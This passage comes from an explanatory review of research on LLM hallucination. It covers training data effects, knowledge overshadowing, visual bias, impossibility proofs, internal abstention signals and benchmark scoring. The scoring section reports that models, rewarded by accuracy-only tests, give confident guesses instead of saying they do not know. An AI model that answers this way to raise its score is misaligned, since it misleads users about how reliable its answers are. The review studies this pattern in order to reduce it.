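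*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier studies of why this happens. According to the review, newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that an unfamiliar person lives in Hubbard County may then be more likely to name Hubbard County when asked about someone else. The review also reports that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples they trained on, so a model trained on confident answers to such examples will also answer confidently.

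Stopping fine-tuning early or removing the unknown facts prevents most of the harm, but the model still doesn't know those facts. The filtering also has to be redone for every model, since each has different gaps. Filtering too strictly can also lower accuracy. Fine-tuning only on the facts the model knew best gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for fine-tuning on facts it got right only some of the time.

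### Contradictory answers

The training text considered so far has been correct, but real sources often disagree. If half the pages that answer a question are right and half are wrong, a model that copied these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 50%. A higher probability would mean that training somehow favours correct answers.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) looked for such a preference using mathematical problems, because a program can check the answers. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, every wrong solution had its own random mistake. In another, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type came from a single false rule.

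When the errors in its training data were scattered, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it assigned 48.8%. This is slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. When the solutions were the same length, the figure was 49.3%, so the model did not favor correct solutions over false ones.

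Most earlier work would have reported a much larger effect for the scattered errors, because it compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer. Suppose the training text gives the correct answer half the time and otherwise gives one of ten wrong answers at random. A model that copies these frequencies assigns the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, but only because the wrong answers split the other 50% among them.

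Krestnikov avoided this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the random process could have produced, about 12 per problem. Comparing the correct solution only with the one error in the training text would have given 77.6% instead of 59%. Another common measure, the share of problems on which the correct solution scores higher than that error, would have given 87.4%. Measured as the excess over 50%, these two figures exaggerate the preference about threefold and fourfold.

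Users do benefit, though, when errors are split among different wrong answers. A model that gives its most probable answer can then be right even if it has no preference for the truth. When the 86-million-parameter models had to write out solutions themselves, those trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%.

Smaller models trained on this text showed no preference for correct solutions. Krestnikov found similar results in larger models, up to three billion parameters.

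| Wrong solutions in the training text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Errors that depend on one digit of the problem | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

*Share of probability on the correct solution, from Krestnikov. Copying frequencies would give about 50% in the first three rows.*

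In the third row, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, so a model could learn to predict the error. The correct solution then fell below 50%. The models may have moved towards the false answers, or only become less confident in the correct one. Even so, the correct solution remained more probable than the wrong solution that the digit determined.

Krestnikov expected models to favour whichever set of answers was simpler to describe, but two experiments failed to show this. The deciding factor seems to be whether a model can predict the errors. In one unexplained exception, a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct, and the correct solution received 55.6% at 86 million parameters.

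A popular misconception is more like the consistent rule than the scattered errors, because thousands of pages can repeat the same wrong answer. Lin and colleagues showed in 2022, with a test called TruthfulQA, that models repeat falsehoods common among people. Krestnikov regards the experiment with a consistent rule as a controlled form of that observation. Misconceptions may also outnumber corrections. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of cases, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. This comparison is fair because there is only one wrong solution.

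Better curation would help with contradictory sources, since models trained without any wrong solutions gave almost all the probability to the correct one. But someone has to know which answers are wrong. A program can check this in mathematics. On other subjects, a curator might keep the claims on which most sources agree, which would remove scattered errors but leave widely shared misconceptions in place. Krestnikov also replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs did not prefer the originals.

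### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

Even where the sources agree, a common fact can replace a rare one in the answer. A model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may name Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, who fits "North Korea" and "famous" but not "singer". *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this "knowledge overshadowing" and shows that it occurs even when all the training text is true.

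The same group measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained models on pairs of statements that differed only in a few tokens and in the answer. One kind of statement was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. They counted how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt.

This error rate rose with the logarithm of the imbalance, so going from 50:1 to 100:1 added about as much error as going from 2:1 to 4:1. The rate also rose as the shared part grew longer relative to the part that differed. Zhang and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When a short prompt described someone putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When the prompt also described the radioactive material and the rest of the thought experiment, the model answered 50%, even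 though the cat was still described as dead.

Larger models made more of these errors, in tests of models with up to 13 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer facts. The two results may be compatible, because an invented person's full name clearly distinguishes one biography from the next, while the statements in Zhang's experiment are nearly identical. A large model could store a rare fact and still answer with the common one when the prompts look alike.

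There is some evidence that the rare fact is often stored. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy without any further training, by having the model answer the prompt twice, once with the neglected word hidden. Their method favours answers that the hidden word makes more probable:

score = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt with the word hidden)

When asked about a famous African researcher in machine learning, one model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose Bengio has a probability of 30% with the word "African" in the prompt and 40% without it, while an African researcher has 10% with the word and 1% without it. Bengio is the most probable answer to the full prompt, but the method gives the African researcher a higher score because the word "African" makes that answer ten times as probable. To exclude nonsense, the method considers only answers that were reasonably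 probable to begin with.

This raised the accuracy of two models on separate tests, though both were still wrong more than half the time. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, improved from 21.6% to 49.5% on the group's own test. Llama 2, a Meta model of similar size and age, improved from 28.8% to 41.9% on a test in which models had to complete a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar last word.

Curators could make the rare statements more frequent, but under the logarithmic law, reducing an imbalance from 100:1 to 50:1 takes twice as many copies of the rare statement and brings only a small improvement. The extra copies also take up space in the training mix, and a statement that becomes common may start to crowd out similar ones.

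### Familiar knowledge against an image

The same thing happens when a model's knowledge conflicts with a picture. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Its image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to write an answer.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) asked five leading models of the time to count features in pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as dogs with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes and chessboards with a missing row. "Biased" here refers to reliance on familiar knowledge, not to social bias. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers fitted the familiar version.

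The 17% average is inflated because one of the seven kinds of picture it covers is optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, on which guessing gives 50%. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%. For animals with an extra leg, it is 2%.

Most of these errors arise after the image is encoded. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy, so the information was available but the language model did not use it. Writing the name of the brand or subject on the altered picture lowered the models' accuracy by another two to six points, while removing the background raised it to 38%. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference.

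*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) shows the influence of wording more directly, by rephrasing a caption without changing its meaning or the picture. In one example, the rephrasing reduced the probability of the word "paddle" given the text alone from 94% to less than 1%, and the model's answer about the image changed from "paddle" to "dog". The examples were selected to show the effect, so they don't indicate how common it is.

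Newer models differ widely on the test by Vo and colleagues. *Seed2.0*, a comparison ByteDance published with its models of the same name, gives scores of 77.4% for the company's largest model, 50.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 21.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The failure is therefore not a fixed property of vision-language models, but general ability does not remove it.

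*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a similar problem with other pictures. GPT-5 answered 93% of counting questions correctly on the originals but 15% on the altered versions, where nearly all its wrong answers would have been right for the original picture. On industrial images, though, it scored higher on the altered versions (85%) than on the originals (73%), so the effect depends on the task.

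More recent models show signs of improvement. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 on WHOOPS, a collection of deliberately strange scenes. Among the pictures chosen for a cropping experiment, familiar knowledge overrode the image in only two to four cases per model, too few for the experiment to work. However, strange scenes may be easier than an extra stripe because the oddity is the point of the picture.

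Showing a model examples first may also help. Vo and colleagues found that seeing other altered pictures, such as pumas with five legs, did not improve a model's counting, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can help. Developers could also add altered pictures to the training data. Photographs of five-legged dogs are rare, so developers would have to generate most of these pictures with other models, which have the same weakness. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

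## Has it been proved that hallucination cannot be eliminated?

Cleaner data, larger models and better training can reduce the errors described so far. Several papers claim to prove that no such improvement could eliminate hallucination. Each defines hallucination differently, and some count the answer "I don't know" as a hallucination, so they often prove less than their titles suggest.

### A truth that contradicts every model

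The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). It uses the same strict definition as Cossio, under which a model hallucinates unless it gives the one correct output for every possible input.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A table records each model's answer to each question. In this invented example, four models answer with numbers.

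| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Model C | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Model D | 4 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| First truth | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Second truth | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

We can now choose the correct answers so that every model gets at least one question wrong. In the first set of correct answers, the answer to question 1 is Model A's answer plus 1, the answer to question 2 is Model B's answer plus 1, and so on down the diagonal. A model can still be right about other questions, as Model B is about question 4.

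In the second truth, the correct answer to each question is 1 more than the largest answer from the top of its column down to the diagonal. Model A is then wrong about every question, Model B about every question from the second onwards, and Model C about every question from the third. If the lists of models and questions both go on for ever, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The full proof gives every training stage of every model its own row, so further training doesn't help. The list can include every program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers all existing language models. There is therefore a single truth that every program on the list gets wrong somewhere. A program could compute this truth by running the models and adding 1 to their answers, but that program is not on the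 list. Having a model check its own answers doesn't help either, because a model with a checking step is another row.

The proof's weakness is that Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers after the models' answers are fixed. It shows that some set of correct answers would make a given model wrong, but not that this set has anything to do with what people ask. They also name real tasks that are too hard for existing models, such as listing every string of n characters made from two letters. For n = 100 the list has about 10³⁰ entries. The sensible reply would be that the list is too long to print, which counts as a hallucination only under their definition.

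They concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. If a model answers even one question outside its training data, they can construct a possible world in which that answer is wrong, though again it may be right in the actual world. They also concede that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as a database.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) develops this last exception. It treats retrieval, which fetches documents when a question is asked, as an "oracle", a hypothetical device that can answer questions no program can. It proves that a model with an oracle escapes the limit. However, a real document collection is finite, so it helps only with questions its documents answer.

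The diagonal argument rules out a model that gives the one correct output for every possible input. It does not show how often a model will be wrong on the questions people ask, or that a model must give a wrong answer when it could abstain.

### Questions that no program can answer

Other proofs start from a real problem instead of an invented truth. One example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that must answer yes or no to such questions will be wrong about infinitely many of them.

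Suppose a model were wrong about only a thousand questions of whether a program halts. Someone could put the correct answers to those thousand in a table, check each new question against the table first, and use the model for everything else. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof depends on the model having to answer yes or no. A system could avoid ever giving a wrong answer by running the program for a million steps, answering "it stops" if it has stopped by then, and otherwise saying "I don't know".

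Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, draw a much broader conclusion from Turing's result. They argue that every stage of a model's work, from collecting the training data to checking the output, has some probability of producing what they call "structural hallucinations". For the writing stage, they reason that a language model cannot determine in advance when it will stop writing, so it cannot determine what it will write, and therefore it may write anything, including falsehoods.

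This doesn't follow. Turing showed that no single method predicts the behaviour of all programs, but many individual programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I don't know" and stops.

Their argument about training data has a different problem, which is that it can count an obvious truth as a hallucination. Banerjee and colleagues consider a model that writes that there are true facts beyond its training data. They count this as a hallucination if it is false, but also if it is true, because nothing in the training data can verify it.

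### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that there is one truth about which every possible model is wrong infinitely often. But they point out that infinitely many errors can have a very small total probability.

Suppose the questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and people ask question i with probability 1/2ⁱ. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but the probability that a user asks one of them is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

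Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, whatever the truth is. The training answers must be correct, and users' questions must come from the same source as the training questions. Their proof uses a program that memorises the training answers and returns a blank for any other question. There are only finitely many questions below any given length, and very long ones are rare, so a large enough training set will include nearly everything users ask. The result holds even if blanks count as errors rather than abstentions.

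They acknowledge that the amount of data required is absurd. With an alphabet of 27 characters, and if only 0.4% of questions are longer than 20 characters, their formula requires more than 10³⁴ examples to be 99% sure of an error probability below 1%. The main pretraining text of Olmo 3 has about 6 × 10¹² tokens. They also show that no method can do much better without assuming something about how language works.

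They set out only to show that the diagonal argument doesn't explain why models hallucinate in practice, and they succeed. It remains possible in principle to make errors too rare to matter. Engineers already accept a similar standard in data compression, where Claude Shannon's coding theorem allows a small probability of losing information.

The assumption that users' questions resemble the training questions is easier to dispute. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that an intelligent system has to deal with a world where the future may differ from the past. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the day it is slaughtered.

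Xu separates errors of memory from errors of generalisation. Errors of memory contradict the model's own training data, and developers can in principle correct them because the data are finite. Errors of generalisation occur when a model extends a pattern to a new case, where it can be wrong in a way that no amount of past data would have revealed. Xu regards only errors of generalisation as inevitable. The argument doesn't need infinitely many questions, and Xu criticises the diagonal proof for relying on them, since real inputs and outputs have a limited length.

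If the world can change in any way at all, nobody can guarantee a low error rate in advance. Errors could still stay rare where the world changes slowly and developers keep a model up to date.

Xu also rejects abstention as a general solution, because a model that says "I don't know" about everything outside its records is no better than a database. For example, a model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. This is a fair objection to abstaining on every new question, but the answer to 1 × 2 follows from the two learned facts, so giving it doesn't risk a wrong generalisation. A model could answer questions of this kind and abstain on the rest, provided it can tell them apart.

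### The cost of saying only true things

A model that avoids all false statements may have to leave out many true ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this with a game between an algorithm and an opponent. Both share a list of candidate "languages", each an infinite set of strings. The opponent secretly picks one as the target, which we can think of as the set of all true statements.

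The opponent then reveals members of the target one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm outputs a new string, but it is never told whether the string was correct. It wins if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the target.

Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers, the integers from −1 upwards, the integers from −2 upwards, and so on. An algorithm that tries to name the target can fail for ever. The opponent shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "from −1 upwards". If it never does, that set is the target and the algorithm has failed to name it. Otherwise, the opponent shows −2 and continues until the algorithm guesses "from −2 upwards", then shows −3, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is "all integers", but the algorithm keeps making wrong guesses.

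Producing a valid new number is much easier. The algorithm can always name a number larger than any it has seen, and such a number belongs to every candidate.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can win this game for any countable list of languages, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. So in their setting, an algorithm can stop hallucinating after seeing only true examples. However, the algorithm has unlimited computing power, and it may be unable to detect when it has made its last error. If the list is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough for it to stop making errors.

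The drawback is a loss of breadth. In the example, the algorithm never outputs a negative number, although infinitely many may be valid. In general, an algorithm may have to limit its output to narrower and narrower parts of the target.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most interesting lists no language model can avoid this cost. Suppose a model eventually produced only valid strings and could produce every valid string it hadn't seen. Its possible outputs, together with the examples, would be exactly the target. Someone could then identify the target by comparing these strings with the candidates, but identifying the target is impossible for lists like the one above. The argument requires a way to check whether the model could ever produce a given string, and the paper shows that such a check exists for any model that writes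 one token at a time.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also found the trade-off unavoidable under their own definition of breadth. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the conclusion to all the formal definitions in that earlier work.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report their earlier result that a model that makes no errors in the long run can still always produce at least half of the target, measured by ranking the target's members and counting further and further down the ranking. The guarantee stops at half because the model gets no credit for strings that the opponent reveals first, not because it has to avoid errors. Even a model that knew the target would lose about half of the strings this way.

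The new results measure coverage in every large region of the target, and for some lists the guaranteed share is zero. A model could therefore cover half of the truth overall but almost none of it on some topics. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, a model that does as well as possible for one target may have to do worse for another.

This line of work shows that a model that learns only from true statements cannot both stop making errors and still be able to say everything true. But a useful model doesn't need to be able to say everything true. A model that abstains when unsure and gives a reasonable number of right answers is still possible.

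The trade-off also disappears if the training data include false statements labelled as false. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a model can then have both validity and full breadth for every countable list. If the target is "from −2 upwards", for example, the opponent must eventually reveal that −3 is wrong, which excludes every larger candidate. The proof doesn't establish how many labels a real subject would need.

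### How much of what is new is false

The theorems about this game don't give an error rate. Das and Srivastava do, for models that produce statements absent from their training data. As before, they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest number of statements that can be true, U the number of unseen statements and g the share of the model's output that consists of unseen statements. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

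hallucination rate ≥ g × (1 − K/(δU))

Suppose there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, and unseen statements make up 20% of a model's output. With 95% probability, the model's hallucination rate is at least 19.6%, so almost all the unseen statements it produces are false. Concentrating on a few unseen statements instead of spreading its output over many is unlikely to help, because those few are probably false too.

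Das and Srivastava tested the relation on very simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new texts in each model's output closely tracked the share that a human judge and four language models rejected. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so this is weak evidence about factual errors.

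If the assumptions hold, the bound means that a model cannot keep stating new facts while making only rare errors. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on what the statements mean could reduce hallucination without stopping a model from saying new things. This fits the finding about labelled errors, since feedback gives the model a way to tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods.

### Limits of automatic detection

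If a model can't avoid errors, another program might be able to catch them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study such a detector in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. It sees true examples, can check whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a falsehood. They prove that such a detector exists for exactly those lists of languages where an algorithm could identify the target language.

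In the example with integers, suppose the model can produce any integer. It makes no errors if the target is "all integers", but it makes some if the target is "from −2 upwards". The opponent can keep the detector from settling on the right verdict by showing a lower number each time the detector decides that the model hallucinates.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each candidate is the set of multiples of some number, and state that detection is impossible there. This appears to be a slip, because the smallest number in the target set eventually appears among the examples and identifies the set. Their theorem doesn't depend on this example.

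Adding labelled errors makes detection possible for every countable list. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. Bowen Xu is less hopeful, arguing that a detector must also generalise to cases it hasn't seen, so its mistakes replace the model's. Both arguments concern perfect detection, so neither rules out a detector that catches most errors, which might be enough to make the remaining ones rare.

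### Combining partial knowledge

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) compares writing an answer to an auction in which parts of the model, each with some knowledge, compete to influence the result. An ideal answer would report that knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the parts supplied, use every relevant part, and be the best answer the knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts can meet all four requirements when they compete over a fact they all hold.

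Suppose a user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has learned that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended. If it replied that it had no information, it would leave out what it has learned, and if it announced an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, it would be making that up. It could also reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the outcome. This reply is true and uses all the relevant information. The only drawback Karpowicz mentions is that users may find it irritating.

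The theorem therefore rules out none of the three kinds of elimination. Karpowicz says it doesn't prove that failure is inevitable for every model or every question, or that the resulting answer is false. The theorem establishes excess confidence relative to a chosen way of dividing the model into parts. In the version for transformers, the design behind most language models, dividing the model differently changes the excess but not the answer.

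### Answering from a checked list

Kalavasis and colleagues note that a model that always writes "I am a language model" never hallucinates. A more useful system would answer from a list that people have checked and abstain on everything else, and all its answers would be true if the list were correct. OpenAI gives a similar example of a program with a calculator and a fixed set of questions.

None of the theorems rules out such a system. The diagonal proof counts abstentions as errors, and the halting proof doesn't allow them. In Das and Srivastava's setting, the system doesn't hallucinate because it never says anything new.

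Such a system is hard to make useful. If it accepts only questions worded exactly as on the list, it will abstain on most of what people ask. If it accepts other wordings, it has to judge which questions mean the same thing, and it might answer "Who wrote the screenplay of *Frankenstein*?" with the name of the novelist. The list also goes out of date.

OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain from answering. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered. The two claims are compatible, since a model that abstains on those questions loses accuracy without stating anything false.

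OpenAI adds that a small model may be able to identify its limits more easily. A model with no ability in Māori can say so when it gets a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Large chatbots usually have to make this estimate, because they have a little information about almost everything. Guo and Li's result on limited memory suggests that they can't always do this successfully, since in that setting no confidence threshold separates all the falsehoods from the facts.

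## Why do models answer when they do not know?

None of the theorems rules out a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer. To build one, developers need a signal inside the model that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't, and training that rewards the model for abstaining when it can't answer. Researchers have found such signals but disagree about which ones a model uses, and most training and testing still rewards guessing.

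### Signals of missing knowledge

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to break these numbers into features, which are patterns that become active when the text concerns a particular thing, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature, which they call steering, and watch how the output changes.

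In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that the model refuses by default and that features marking a known entity suppress the refusal. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features suppress those that lead to a refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, nothing suppresses the refusal, and the model replies that it can't find a record of such a sports figure.

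This mechanism can misfire when the name is familiar but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The features for a known name were weakly active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer, as it already did for a less famous researcher. The signal seems to have tracked whether the person was familiar, not whether his papers were.

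*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a small Google model. These features distinguish films, songs, cities and basketball players the model gets facts right about from those it gets everything wrong about. Steering them can make the model refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones. The features came from the model before post-training, but they also affect refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have used a distinction the model learned in pretraining.

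Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, dispute how much these features matter in normal use. They confirmed that steering works, since strengthening the feature for unknown entities raised Gemma's abstention rate from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about such entities. But this pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set it near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

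The feature for known entities did no better. Over 500 pairs of questions, Gemma's accuracy was about 11 points higher when the question used a familiar name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias, such as BFP4F. Copying the model's whole internal state at the familiar name into its run on the alias version recovered nearly all of this difference, but copying only the feature recovered none of it.

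Che and Li then tried a broader measure of familiarity, the average difference between the internal numbers for known and unknown entities. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from questions about unknown entities into matching questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention. Copying in the opposite direction removed only 7% of the difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the first test reproduced 27% of the difference and the second removed 61%.

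So these models do contain information about what is familiar, but this information doesn't seem to work through a single switch. Che and Li tested only small models, not Claude. But Lindsey and colleagues also needed unusually strong steering, and thought they had found only part of the mechanism.

A signal can also be present but too weak to change whether the model answers. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the scores a model gives to every possible token just before it writes the first token of its reply. It takes the highest score of any token that begins an answer and subtracts the highest score of any that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive difference means that the model is about to answer, and this matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

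Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were tested on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the difference was higher for the answerable question 81% of the time. But the difference was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

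About 5% of a typical model's components accounted for the decision to answer or abstain. Those that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying these later components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that were answered from 30% to 20%, but it raised the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32% to about 42%.

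Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier on the components' outputs than by amplifying the components. The classifier correctly decided whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models themselves. A classifier that used the same number of other components did no better than the models. Most of the gain came from reducing needless abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13%. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the figures suggest, unwarranted answers fell only from 30% to about 25%. The experiment also did not test the most familiar kind of hallucination, a wrong answer to an answerable question.

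### Why guessing pays

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. They examined ten influential tests, and only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, the grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

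Developers use test scores to choose their data, their training methods and the model they release. A change that halves false answers but slightly lowers accuracy makes the model look worse. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues doubt that more tests of hallucination would help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

The usual remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of

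c − L(1 − c) = (1 + L)c − L

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, when

c > L/(1 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so guessing a stranger's birthday raises the expected score even though the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 50%, 75% and 90%. The earlier example illustrates the effect with a calibrated model that faces 200 questions and has a 90% chance of being right on each question in one half and a 30% chance on each in the other.

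| Penalty L | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score if it answers all 200 | Expected score if it answers the likelier 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 120 | 90 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 75% | −120 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −600 | 0 |

*Calculated from the threshold rule. Abstaining on everything scores 0.*

In the last row, the 100 more likely answers earn 90 points and lose 90. Their probability of being correct equals the threshold, so giving them is no better or worse than abstaining.

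An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving L/(1 + L) points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If L = 3, an abstention earns 0.75 points, so a student should answer only when more than 75% sure.

No single penalty for errors suits every question, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when they carry a heavy one, as students do in exams.

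### Testing the stated rule

To see whether this would change which methods developers have reason to adopt, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing hallucination on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers to each question agreed. If they did, the first answer counted as the reply. Otherwise the reply was "I don't know".

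When the question included no scoring rule, the check greatly reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models. It raised every score when the question stated a rule.

| Model | Right answers, no rule stated | Wrong answers, no rule stated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
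| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

*Results without and with the consistency check, from Kalai and colleagues. The wrong answers are calculated from two of their scores and so are approximate.*

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. A leaderboard based on accuracy would show only the drop, so a developer competing on it would leave the check out.

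At a penalty of 0, a model should always guess, so Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore comes from having a second attempt and isn't evidence about hallucination. It does show that a developer can build in two attempts and a comparison without losing accuracy, provided the model can tell which kind of scoring applies.

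Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to make its best guess, so it had been abstaining on many questions it could get right. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

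However, the models did not abstain nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rule. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

### Training on right and wrong answers

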